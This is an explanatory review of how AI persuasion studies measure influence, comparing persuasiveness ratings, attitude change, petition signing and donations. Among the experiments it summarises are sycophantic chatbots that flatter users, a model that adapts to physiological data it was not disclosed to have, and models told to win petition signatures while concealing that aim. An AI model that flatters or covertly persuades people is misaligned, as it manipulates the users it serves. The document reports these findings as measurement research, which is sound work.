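Questionnaires often combine ratings of agreement, trust and persuasiveness. *Can I Influence You?*, a paper on how to build persuasiveness scales, lists earlier measures whose items include "convincing" and "influence me", but also "trustworthy content" and "I enjoy using this feature". The Perceived Argument Strength Scale, one of the sources for the questionnaire in *Perceived effectiveness rating scales applied to insomnia help-seeking messages*, includes agreement among its seven components. Suppose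 a chatbot tells people what they already think, which raises their ratings for agreement and believability from 3 to 5 out of 5 while the other five stay the same. The average rises by nearly 0.6 points, and a researcher who published only the average would report a more persuasive chatbot.

### Ratings in health campaigns

Researchers who design health campaigns have argued about these ratings for years, because they often show draft advertisements to a small audience and pick the one rated highest. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude.

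That figure includes a correction for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by measurement error. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. If both scales had a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.33 would become 0.41. Even after correction, the two measures share only about 17% of their variance (0.41²). Dillard, Weber and Vail concluded that ratings were valuable for developing campaigns, but left open whether high ratings cause attitude change and whether ratings are biased.

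The 0.41 is a person-level correlation, meaning that people who rated a message highly also tended to favour its position. A campaign designer, however, wants to know whether the higher-rated message changes more minds. In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe tested this with 151 pairs of messages from 35 studies. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Across the 35 studies, the average condition-level correlation, with each message as a condition, was −0.05.

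Some of the misses must be due to chance, since studies of ordinary size often misrank messages with similar effects. But *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes a later review by O'Keefe in which attitudes and behaviour favoured the same message in 82% of comparisons, despite similar noise. If the 151 pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error around the 58% would be about 8 points either way. Ratings may therefore have some value for choosing messages, but probably not much.

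O'Keefe argued in 2020 that no person-level correlation, however strong, can answer the designer's question. One invented example has three messages and four people per message:

| Message | Ratings | Actual effects on the same people | Average rating | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 67 | 63 |
| B | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 63 | 67 |

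Across the 12 people, the correlation between rating and effect is 0.96, but the order of the messages by average rating is the exact reverse of their order by average effect. As in the invented toll experiment, the correlation comes almost entirely from differences between people.

People who rate a message highly often go on to change, and O'Keefe suggested that this is because people who are already ready to change tend to give higher ratings. A smoker who has set a date to quit may find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while a committed smoker finds it silly. If the first has quit six months later and the second hasn't, their ratings will have predicted the difference even though the advertisement influenced neither of them. Several studies fit this account. Smokers who planned to quit rated such advertisements higher, and people who had already had the HPV vaccine gave higher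 ratings to messages recommending it.

### The defence of ratings

Other health communication researchers have more confidence in the ratings. Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007), in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, fitted statistical models to data on messages that appealed to fear. The results supported the view that perceived effectiveness leads to persuasion over the view that people call a message effective because it has persuaded them. However, two of the datasets recorded everything at a single time, which makes it hard to tell which caused the other. Even if perceived effectiveness does help to persuade, messages may differ in other ways that matter more.

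Randomised trials provide stronger evidence on whether ratings reflect real effects. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites one such trial, of vaping prevention advertisements, as evidence that ratings are a valid proxy. The paper's own finding depends on that claim, because it measured persuasiveness with a five-point rating of each advertisement in its study.

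In the vaping trial, 1,514 American teenagers watched either prevention advertisements or neutral videos about vaping in three weekly sessions. At the first session, the advertisements scored 0.89 standard deviations higher than the neutral videos on effects perceptions. Three weeks later, the teenagers who had seen the advertisements were 0.17 standard deviations less open to vaping.

It is easier to tell a campaign advertisement from a neutral video than to tell which of two campaign advertisements works better. The trial also compared two sets of real advertisements, one about damage to health and the other about addiction. The health set scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on effects perceptions. The group that saw it was also less open to vaping, but by only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance, so the trial couldn't show that the higher-rated set was more effective.

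Defenders also cite studies that use a group's average rating of each advertisement to predict the intentions of individual viewers. This prevents one person's prior opinion from raising both the rating and the intention. O'Keefe objects that in one of these studies each viewer saw four advertisements before reporting any intentions, so nobody can tell how effective each one was.

The evidence on both sides is compatible with ratings being useful for telling a persuasive message from an irrelevant one but poor for ranking messages of similar quality. Most comparisons of AI models and strategies involve the second, harder task, since every version is meant to persuade.

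### Flattery, hidden sensing and changes of opinion

A chatbot that flatters its users could plausibly get high ratings without changing anyone's mind. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 British adults to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. The control group then recorded their own views, while everyone else talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. In one conversation group, the researchers assigned GPT-4o the view that feminism had not gone far enough; in another, the view that it had gone too far; and in the third, no view. They never told it to persuade.

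Compared with the control group, people ended 0.96 points closer to "not far enough" when the model took that side, 0.38 points closer to "too far" when it took the other side, and 0.37 points closer to "not far enough" when it had no assigned view. Yet ratings of the model's persuasiveness did not differ significantly between these three groups.

The transcripts show that the model argued differently in the two groups, which these ratings did not detect. When participants disagreed with the model, it engaged with their reasons in 83% of conversations where it argued "not far enough", but in only about a quarter of those where it argued "too far". It also hedged and changed the subject more often when arguing "too far".

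Frantzi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check 452 transcripts for sycophancy, which they defined as reinforcing the user's opinion while avoiding any real challenge to it. Participants in sycophantic conversations felt 2.65 points more aligned with the model, rated it 1.70 points more persuasive, and reported more positive feelings. But sycophancy had almost no association with opinion change, with an estimate of −0.05 points.

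Sycophancy is clearly linked to people's experience, but the evidence that it doesn't affect their opinions is weak. The judge found sycophancy in 98% of conversations where the model had no assigned view and in 87% of the others, leaving only about 40 conversations without it for comparison. The 95% interval around the estimate runs from roughly −0.54 to 0.44, which includes an effect as large as that of the "too far" model.

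The analysis also appears to use the original opinion scale, on which successful persuasion lowers scores in one group and raises them in another. If sycophancy made the model more persuasive in both groups, the effects could partly cancel out. Because the researchers observed sycophancy instead of assigning it, people who were easy to agree with may have received more flattery and also given higher ratings. A proper test would randomly assign some people to a flattering version of the model.

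In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) planned from the start to treat perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. Each of their 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset and had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participant had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

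Before they knew which chatbot used sensing, participants rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Over the whole session, attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing than without, on a seven-point scale. People moved at least one point towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The sensing chatbot therefore did better on both rated persuasiveness and attitude change, although the instructions to adapt may have mattered more than the headset data.

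When people were told about the sensing, ratings dropped by about 1.6 points and the advantage of sensing shrank to 0.33 points, but attitudes showed no such drop. A researcher who measured only ratings might conclude that disclosure protects people, even though the attitude results showed no protection.

Neither conclusion is reliable with only 24 participants, particularly because disclosure always came in the second half of the session, when they may have been tired of the exercise. Average ratings had also fallen to about 2, which left little room for the less persuasive version to score lower. But the interviews show that a gap between the two measures can arise without any confusion. One participant said the chatbot had not changed their mind because their opinion was already very strong, and added, "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid."

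### When the source matters

People's view of the source can still affect how much an AI persuades them. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the idea that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the consensus view among academic economists without inventing evidence.

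Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version also gave facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and included a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

Agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest warning. The strongest warning therefore reduced belief correction by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). Without a warning, 34% of people abandoned their misconception completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. A warning that AI systems may be biased, which didn't specify the direction of the bias, made almost no difference.

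The strongest warning reduced both the AI's influence on beliefs and people's ratings of it, but by different amounts. It left agreement with the misconception 0.22 standard deviations higher than it would have been without the warning. It lowered perceived persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations, but general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10. People's trust in AI before the experiment also didn't predict how much the warning affected them. A study that measured only general trust would therefore have made the warning's effect look much smaller than it was.

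The warning had a more direct effect on a narrower belief, that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party. Judging by the transcripts, people responded by writing more and arguing back more, but they were not detectably more dismissive.

Labelling a model as Chinese had no comparable effect on persuasion. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 Americans that they would talk to a new model from either an American or a Chinese company. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which argued against their opinion on government surveillance or social media.

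Before the conversation, participants rated their human-like trust in the model (its goodwill and integrity) and their functionality trust (its competence). The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations but did not affect functionality trust. Attitudes moved towards the AI's position by about 10 points out of 100 on average, with no significant difference between the labels. The stance people expressed during the conversation, as scored by GPT-5.5, also moved about the same amount under both labels.

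A non-significant difference may only mean that a study was too small, so Liu and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out differences above a chosen size. They ruled out differences larger than 0.28 standard deviations in either direction for attitude change, and larger than 0.20 for expressed stance. The limit for attitude change is too loose to exclude an effect about the size DiGiuseppe and Robison found. A Bayesian comparison also favoured no difference in attitude change, by about 12 to 1. Together, these results make a large effect of the label unlikely but leave a modest one possible.

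The results of the two experiments are consistent if participants care mainly about whether the AI is biased against them on the topic being discussed. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that it might be. Liu and colleagues' introduction praised the model's technology without mentioning bias, and after the conversation participants rated the two supposed models as about equally objective.

In three of the four groups in the national-origin experiment, people who rated the model as more objective also changed their attitudes more. This only suggests that seeing a model as objective makes people easier to persuade, because people who have come to agree with an AI may then be more inclined to call it objective. Researchers could test the explanation by giving the same chatbot an American or a Chinese label and, within each group, warning a random half that it was biased on the topic.

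Averaging the two kinds of trust could also hide how each relates to persuasion. Among people who discussed surveillance with the supposedly Chinese model, those with higher functionality trust moved further towards its position (standardised association 0.24), while those with higher human-like trust moved less (−0.28). These associations would largely cancel in a combined score. The pattern comes from an exploratory analysis of one subgroup and may not replicate.

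### Uses for ratings

Ratings are the right measure for questions about experience, such as whether people felt understood by a chatbot or would talk to it again. These answers can also matter for influence, because a chatbot can't persuade people who avoid it. The strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made people 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. This effect could not have been measured with a belief scale.

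Ratings can also help explain a change in attitudes if researchers collect them at the right time. For trust, that means before the conversation, because trust measured afterwards may be a result of it. If O'Keefe is right that high ratings reflect readiness to change, they could help a campaign find receptive people, even when they can't show which message to use.

When researchers are choosing between AI models or strategies, ratings are useful mainly for discarding obvious failures before testing the rest on attitudes or behaviour. Replacing that test with ratings would require good evidence that average ratings and effects correlate strongly across conditions, and none of the four AI studies described here had more than four conditions. Even with 15 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 between average ratings and attitude effects would have a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.81. With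 30 models, the interval would run from 0.17 to 0.73. Neither interval allows for error in each model's own results. The ratings and attitude measurements should also come from separate groups of people, so that one person's enthusiasm for a chatbot cannot raise both.

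## Petitions, donations and other behaviour

People who worry about AI persuasion are usually concerned about what it could lead others to do, such as vote for a candidate or refuse a vaccine. Few experiments measure such actions. Most that measure behaviour record smaller actions that participants can complete during the survey, and these vary widely in how much they require of participants.

### What different actions cost

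| Outcome | What the participant gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | Nothing | Saying how likely they would be to share a post |
| Click | A few seconds | Clicking a button that raises money for a charity |
| Signature | Name, email address and freedom from campaign emails | Signing a real petition |
| Money | The sum they give | Donating part of a study bonus |
| Repeated action | Time or money, many times over | Giving every month or volunteering regularly |

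Stated intentions require the least effort from participants and are the least realistic outcome, because people can say they will act and then do nothing. Responses to the mock posts in the conspiracy experiments count as stated intentions, because Costello and colleagues asked participants only how likely they would be to share the posts.

Behaviours that take more effort or money are usually more realistic measures, with some exceptions. In one of the petition experiments, people could click up to 100 times to raise 3p per click for a campaign group. This takes more effort than signing a petition, but hardly anyone raises money that way outside a study. Signing a real petition costs no money, but campaigners ask people to do it every day.

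Donations in experiments usually come out of a bonus that researchers have just added to participants' pay, which people may give away more easily than their savings. None of the AI experiments described here measured regular giving or volunteering. The closest measure was a second chance to donate, several months after a single conversation.

### Actions as evidence of belief

Acting on an attitude usually takes more effort than stating it, but actions can still be a poor measure of what people think. In the 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and nearly every hotel and restaurant served them. When he later wrote to the same businesses, most of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. Anyone who measured prejudice by service alone would have found almost none. A persuasion textbook from Kendall Hunt (2017)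 suggests that the staff may have cared more about being polite, avoiding a fuss or earning money than about acting on their prejudice.

The same textbook describes a 1969 review of 42 studies, in which the psychologist Allan Wicker argued that attitudes and behaviour had little to do with each other. Later researchers found closer links when they asked about people's attitude to a specific act, which had correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 with intending to do it or doing it. Ruth's attitude to signing a petition should therefore be a better predictor of whether she signs than her attitude to road tolls.

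Ruth might sign because she has come to support the toll. She might also sign because refusing feels rude after a friendly conversation, because she signs most petitions she sees, or because the chatbot got her to say she would. The campaign can count her signature in every case, but only the first reason involves a change of attitude.

Signing a petition is the right measure of whether an AI can get people to sign, but it has its own distortions as a measure of what they think. It offers some protection against demand effects, because a participant who wants to please the researchers can easily move a slider but has to give an email address to sign.

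### The petition experiments

The most direct comparison of attitudes and actions comes from two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant received one of eight real petitions at random, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and its sponsor on seven-point scales, talked with an AI for about seven minutes, rated their support again, and then could sign the petition. The AI was instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. For about a fifth of participants, the control group, the AI instead discussed a neutral subject.

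The first experiment, in September 2025, used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model received one of three kinds of instruction: to give facts about the issue, to give facts about the sponsor, or to follow a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. The second experiment, in March 2026, used four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared eight strategies.

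| Effect of the persuasive conversation | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Chose the petition's sponsor over another charity | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of study bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | – |
| Clicks to raise money, out of 100 | +2.3 | – |

The behavioural outcomes also differ from one another. The AI had a large effect on petition signing but added only about 8p to the average donation, which came from bonuses of between 50p and £4. The effect on clicks depended partly on one petition about child poverty and was no longer statistically significant without it.

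The effect on signing was also larger than the effect on attitudes, contrary to the usual assumption that actions are harder to shift than opinions. In the March experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the 19.7-point effect on signing is at least 0.197 / 0.5 = 0.39 standard deviations.

Measured attitude change can explain only part of this effect. Suppose the chance of signing rose linearly with support and the two were perfectly correlated. Because a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, a rise of 0.15 standard deviations in support would add at most 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points, to signing, leaving more than 12 points unexplained.

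Some of the remainder probably comes from the request itself. People in the control group chatted about a topic such as recycling and were then offered a petition that their chatbot had not mentioned. The others had just spent seven minutes discussing the petition with an AI that was trying to get them to sign it. The measured effect therefore combines persuasion with familiarity and encouragement to act. Researchers could separate these by adding a control group whose chatbot describes the petition neutrally and invites people to sign.

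It isn't clear why the effect was larger in March. The new strategies can't explain the whole increase, because both experiments included the instruction to give facts about the issue, and its effect on signing rose from about 12 points to 16. The models, the participants and two of the petitions had also changed.

### Strategies that changed minds and strategies that got signatures

The eight strategies in the March experiment came from existing research on persuasion. Three relied on feelings or self-image: provoking sympathy and outrage, asking people to imagine regretting inaction, and describing them as the kind of person who acts on their values. One had people make a concrete plan for when and how to act, which psychologists call an implementation intention. Another, commitment escalation, led them step by step from shared values to an explicit pledge. Two provided information, one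 about the issue and the other about what individual actions achieve. The last let the model choose among the other seven.

All eight strategies increased petition signing. The combined strategy increased it most, by 23.7 percentage points, followed by concrete plans at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Facts about the issue increased it least, by 16.2 points, although they were among the best strategies for changing attitudes. An organiser who chose facts because of their results on an attitude scale would collect about 75 fewer signatures per 1,000 conversations than one who used the combined strategy.

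The September experiment gave a similar result for attitudes. Facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. But signing rose by about 12 points with the facts and 13 with the random prompts, so the larger change in attitudes did not lead to more signatures.

Attitudes moved mainly among non-supporters, while signing rose mainly among supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues defined supporters as people with a starting score of 6 or 7 out of 7. They checked whether the difference arose because supporters who start at 7 can't score any higher, and concluded that it did not. Supporters may already be so close to signing that a small push is enough.

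### The missing correlation

Across conditions, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was only 0.05 in September (15 combinations of model and instruction) and 0.18 in March (the eight strategies). Neither correlation is significantly different from zero, but both estimates are imprecise because the thousands of participants provide only 15 and eight data points.

The Fisher transformation gives an approximate 95% interval for the correlation *r*. It converts *r* to *z* = artanh(*r*), which has a standard error of 1/√(*k* − 3) for *k* conditions. For the September experiment, *z* is 0.05 and the standard error is 1/√12 = 0.29, so the limits for *z* are about −0.52 and 0.62, which correspond to correlations of −0.47 and 0.55.

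| Experiment | Conditions | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| March 2026 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both combined | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

The last row is based on the assumption that both experiments estimate the same underlying correlation, which may be wrong because one varied models and instructions while the other varied strategies. If the assumption holds, the data are evidence against any correlation much above 0.5. They are consistent with a correlation of 0.4, which would make attitude scales a rough but useful guide to behaviour, and also with one of −0.3, which would make the scales misleading.

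The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. The 15 September conditions came from only five models and three kinds of instruction, so they are not fully independent. The intervals also leave out the error that comes from estimating each condition's effects from a limited number of people. This error weakens the observed correlation and could in principle hide a strong one.

The signing effects in the March experiment spanned only 7.5 points, from 16.2 to 23.7, and their error can be roughly estimated. A test of whether all eight strategies worked equally well gave a chi-squared statistic of 22.42, where chance alone would produce about 7 on average. About 7 / 22.42, or 31%, of the variation between strategies was therefore noise, and the other 69% reflected real differences. That much noise would shrink a true correlation to √0.69, or 83%, of its size, so correcting for it raises the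 estimated correlation from 0.18 to only 0.22.

Noise in the signing effects therefore doesn't explain why the March correlation was so low. The small number of strategies is a bigger problem. The same correction raises the upper limit from 0.79 to about 0.95, so the March experiment alone barely excludes near-perfect agreement. The September experiment had more conditions but only about 430 people in each, compared with about 1,000 in March, so its individual effects were less precise.

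Both outcomes came from the same people, so a condition that happened to get more persuadable participants would tend to have larger effects on both support and signing. This chance imbalance should have produced some positive correlation between the two effects, but little appeared.

The comparison between types of instruction is stronger evidence than the correlation, because it uses thousands of people to test one specific difference. In March, using facts about the issue had an effect on signing about 4 points smaller than the average for the other seven strategies, with a 95% margin of error of no more than 3.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues had explored the role of information in September and specified their test of it before collecting the March data.

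Participants also rated how much they had learned from the conversation. Across the September conditions, average learning correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition, but at −0.15 with the effect on signing it. The approximate intervals, 0.65 to 0.96 and −0.6 to 0.4, do not overlap. The March correlations were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16. Fifteen conditions were therefore enough to detect a strong relationship when there was one. Learning and support are both self-reported, which may have inflated their correlation, but that would not explain why facts about the issue did so poorly at increasing signing.

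There is therefore fairly good evidence that information affects attitudes and petition signing differently, but much weaker evidence that effects on attitudes are of no use in predicting effects on signing.

### O'Keefe's review of older persuasion research

Research on other kinds of persuasion suggests the opposite. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared results within 317 studies of 22 message variations. A message variation is a choice between two forms of the same appeal, such as stressing what people gain by acting or what they lose by not acting. The relative effectiveness of the messages was very similar whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Results for intentions were an especially good guide to results for behaviour.

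The same researcher found that ratings of persuasiveness were little better than chance at picking the more effective message, so the result doesn't come from a general trust in easily collected measures. An earlier article, *Message Generalizations That Support Evidence-Based Persuasive Message Design*, concludes that campaign designers who want to compare messages need not collect behavioural data, because measuring intentions would lead them to the same choice.

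Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to learn about behaviour urgently need to measure it. They cite O'Keefe's review among work showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always match, but O'Keefe's main conclusion is that they usually do when messages are compared with each other.

The two sets of results are easier to compare on one scale. Attitudes and behaviour favoured the same message in 82% of O'Keefe's comparisons. If effects on attitudes and behaviour follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the chance that both favour the same one of two messages is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Agreement of 82% then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. The correlations in the petition experiments, 0.05 and 0.18, correspond to agreement of only 52% and 56%.

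A correlation of 0.84 lies above both intervals in the petition experiments. Correcting for noise raises the upper limit of the March interval to about 0.95, so that interval then includes 0.84. The September interval would include it only if noise had weakened that correlation much more. Chance may therefore explain part of the conflict, but there are also good reasons to expect different results.

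Measures of attitude and behaviour can disagree partly because of which attitude researchers measure. Researchers studying sunscreen messages can ask people how they feel about using sunscreen, which is the behaviour the messages are meant to change. In the petition experiments, participants answered questions about their support for the petition and its sponsor, not about signing. Someone can strongly support a petition but have a low opinion of signing petitions, and an AI could change either view without changing the other.

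The strategies also differ from O'Keefe's message variations, which change how a message makes its case, such as by using a story instead of a statistic. Strategies such as helping someone plan when to act, or getting them to make a pledge, can turn existing support into action without arguing further for the cause. This would weaken the link between attitudes and signing in the March experiment. It can't fully explain the weak link, because the correlation was also near zero in September, when two of the three kinds of instruction were simply to give information.

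Finally, even when the averages for attitudes and behaviour are similar, the message that does better on attitudes in a given study may not do better on behaviour. The typical difference between two forms of a message is small, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10 between the form and the outcome. If most differences are small whichever outcome researchers use, the averages will look alike even when the two measures disagree in many individual studies. The 82% agreement suggests that small differences don't fully explain the similar averages, but it also means that in nearly one comparison in five, the message that did better on attitudes did worse on behaviour.

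O'Keefe's conclusion is therefore most useful for choosing between versions of a message when researchers ask about the exact behaviour they want to encourage. It is a weaker basis for comparing AI strategies that include prompts to act. Data from the petition experiments could test the stronger claim about intentions, because participants said whether they wished to sign before being sent to the petition. If the strategies that most increased this stated wish also produced the most signatures, future comparisons could measure intention instead of signatures.

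### AI against professional fundraisers

In other comparisons, the results for attitudes and behaviour agree. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports three experiments on attitudes and one on donations, in which people exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human without being told which. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters, and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm.

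| Human persuaders | Outcome | Humans' effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | Attitude | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Attitude | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Attitude | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Attitude | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | Attitude | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Professional canvassers | Donation | 6.6 | 14.7 |

AI shifted attitudes by 12.8 points on a 0–100 scale, nearly twice the canvassers' 6.9. Participants also received a real £1 bonus that they could keep or give to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3% of that bonus, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6%. The canvassers knew the cause well, since their firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

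The size of the lead depends partly on how researchers count donations. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 points higher. Only the first comparison is randomised, because the AI also changed who became a donor.

AI's lead in raising donations is surprising given the petition results. Its advantage in changing attitudes seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters', it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Facts about the issue were the weakest strategy for getting people to sign petitions, so one might have expected AI's lead to shrink when the goal was a donation.

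The donation experiment can't test this directly, because it used a different strategy. For attitudes, the AI was told to give facts about the issue, whereas for donations the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what individual gifts achieve. The participants and the mix of models also differed, so the larger lead on donations could have several causes. Researchers could separate these causes by testing both strategies on both outcomes with the same models.

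Text chat may also have disadvantaged the canvassers. Their experience comes from live fundraising, where tone of voice and physical presence may help, and the platform did not let anyone paste in prepared text. AI raised more money than the professionals in written conversation, but the gap could be smaller face to face.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered questions about their attitudes, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 points to 1.4 (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so it had mostly or entirely disappeared.

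The fading of a persuasive effect matters less when people have already acted on it. Save the Children keeps the first donation whatever the donor thinks four months later, and a signature stays on a petition after the signer has lost interest. The immediate effect is therefore the relevant one when people act at once, but a change in attitude or intention has to last until polling day to affect a vote several months away.

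### When an AI adviser has no instruction to persuade

A more recent experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), found no effect on donations. The researchers asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some received no advice. The researchers asked the AI to give advice but didn't ask it to raise donations.

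Participants rated the AI's advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than the human advice, and the AI 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the AI's effect compared with no advice runs from about −£10 to +£1. This is consistent with a substantial fall in donations, but rules out anything like the 21-point increase that Claude produced when it was told to raise money.

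The instruction to persuade probably explains much of this contrast. When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it recommended an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers recommended. It also endorsed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. As with the flattering chatbots discussed earlier, this approval may have raised the ratings without changing any decisions.

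The stakes also differed, but by less than the gap between £1 and £97. If a single winner was drawn from the roughly 420 people who made a decision, promising to give away the whole £97 would have cost each of them 23p on average, less than giving away a guaranteed £1. People may still have thought of the prize as £97 rather than 23p.

### Large and small contrasts

AI's lead over the canvassers on both attitudes and donations is compatible with finding no correlation, across strategies, between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. Suppose that each extra point of effect on attitudes adds one point to the effect on signing, and that each strategy also affects signing in ways unrelated to attitudes, which vary between strategies with a standard deviation of 2 points. If two strategies differ by 6 points on attitudes, the one with the larger effect on attitudes will also have the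 larger effect on signing about 98% of the time. If they differ by 1 point, this falls to 64%, even with perfect measurement.

However, the size of the attitude difference can't explain everything. In the March petition experiment, the strategies' effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, the gap between the smallest and largest effects is nearly 6 points, about the same as AI's lead over the canvassers on attitudes. With a gap that large, a strong link between attitudes and signing would have been visible, but the strategies' effects on signing were close together and in a different order.

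The kind of difference between conditions may matter as much as its size. In the donation experiment, participants rated AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms that the researchers thought might lead people to give, including emotion, information and help with planning. These ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. But if AI really was better at all seven, it should lead on any outcome that depends on them. Strategies given to the same AI are more likely to involve a trade-off, because a conversation spent on facts leaves less time for making a plan. In the petition experiments, each strategy tended to score highest on the mechanism it targeted.

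Agreement on one large contrast is also weak evidence that attitudes and behaviour are linked in general. With only two conditions, such as AI and canvassers, two unrelated measures would rank them in the same order half the time by chance. The donation experiment supports the narrower conclusion that AI's advantage over these canvassers extends to donations. It gives little reason to think that the model or prompt with the best score on an attitude scale will also raise the most money.

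Researchers have to measure behaviour directly to rank strategies by their effect on it, and detecting small differences requires very large samples. If about 40% of people sign a petition, an experiment needs around 9,400 people per strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point difference between two strategies. Testing eight strategies would take about 75,000 people, nearly as many as took part in all the Levers experiments combined.

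## Explanations of the disagreement

In the petition experiments, the strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the conspiracy experiments, arguing for a theory moved beliefs about as much as arguing against it, but arguing against it changed people's posts far more. These gaps could come from noise, a mismatch between the question and the action, the effort that acting takes, separate causes for opinions and actions, or answers that don't reflect what people think. Several of these explanations may be true at once, and their remedies differ. Larger samples would reduce noise, but if opinions and actions have separate causes, even a perfect attitude scale would wrongly rank the strategies by their effect on actions.

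Psychologists have argued over a similar gap, between attitudes and actions, since LaPiere's travels in the 1930s. Wicker's 1969 review was pessimistic about the link, but later meta-analyses contradicted it for differences between people. Kraus, in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, pooled 88 studies and concluded that attitudes substantially predict later behaviour. Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005), in *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, pooled 797 studies and put the correlation at 0.41 for an action of average difficulty under average social pressure. These are person-level correlations, so they can't be used to rank chatbots, but the older research also shows when the link weakens, which helps in judging the explanations.

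### Noise

Suppose that effects on attitudes and effects on signing really do go together across conditions, with a correlation of 0.8. Researchers only have estimates of those effects, each from a limited number of people, and the errors in the estimates blur the relationship. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the standard formula for this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *X* × reliability of *Y*)

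Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that reflects real differences. Low reliability can make a strong relationship look weak. If reliability is 0.5 for the attitude effects and 0.3 for the signing effects, a true correlation of 0.8 between them would appear as 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.31.

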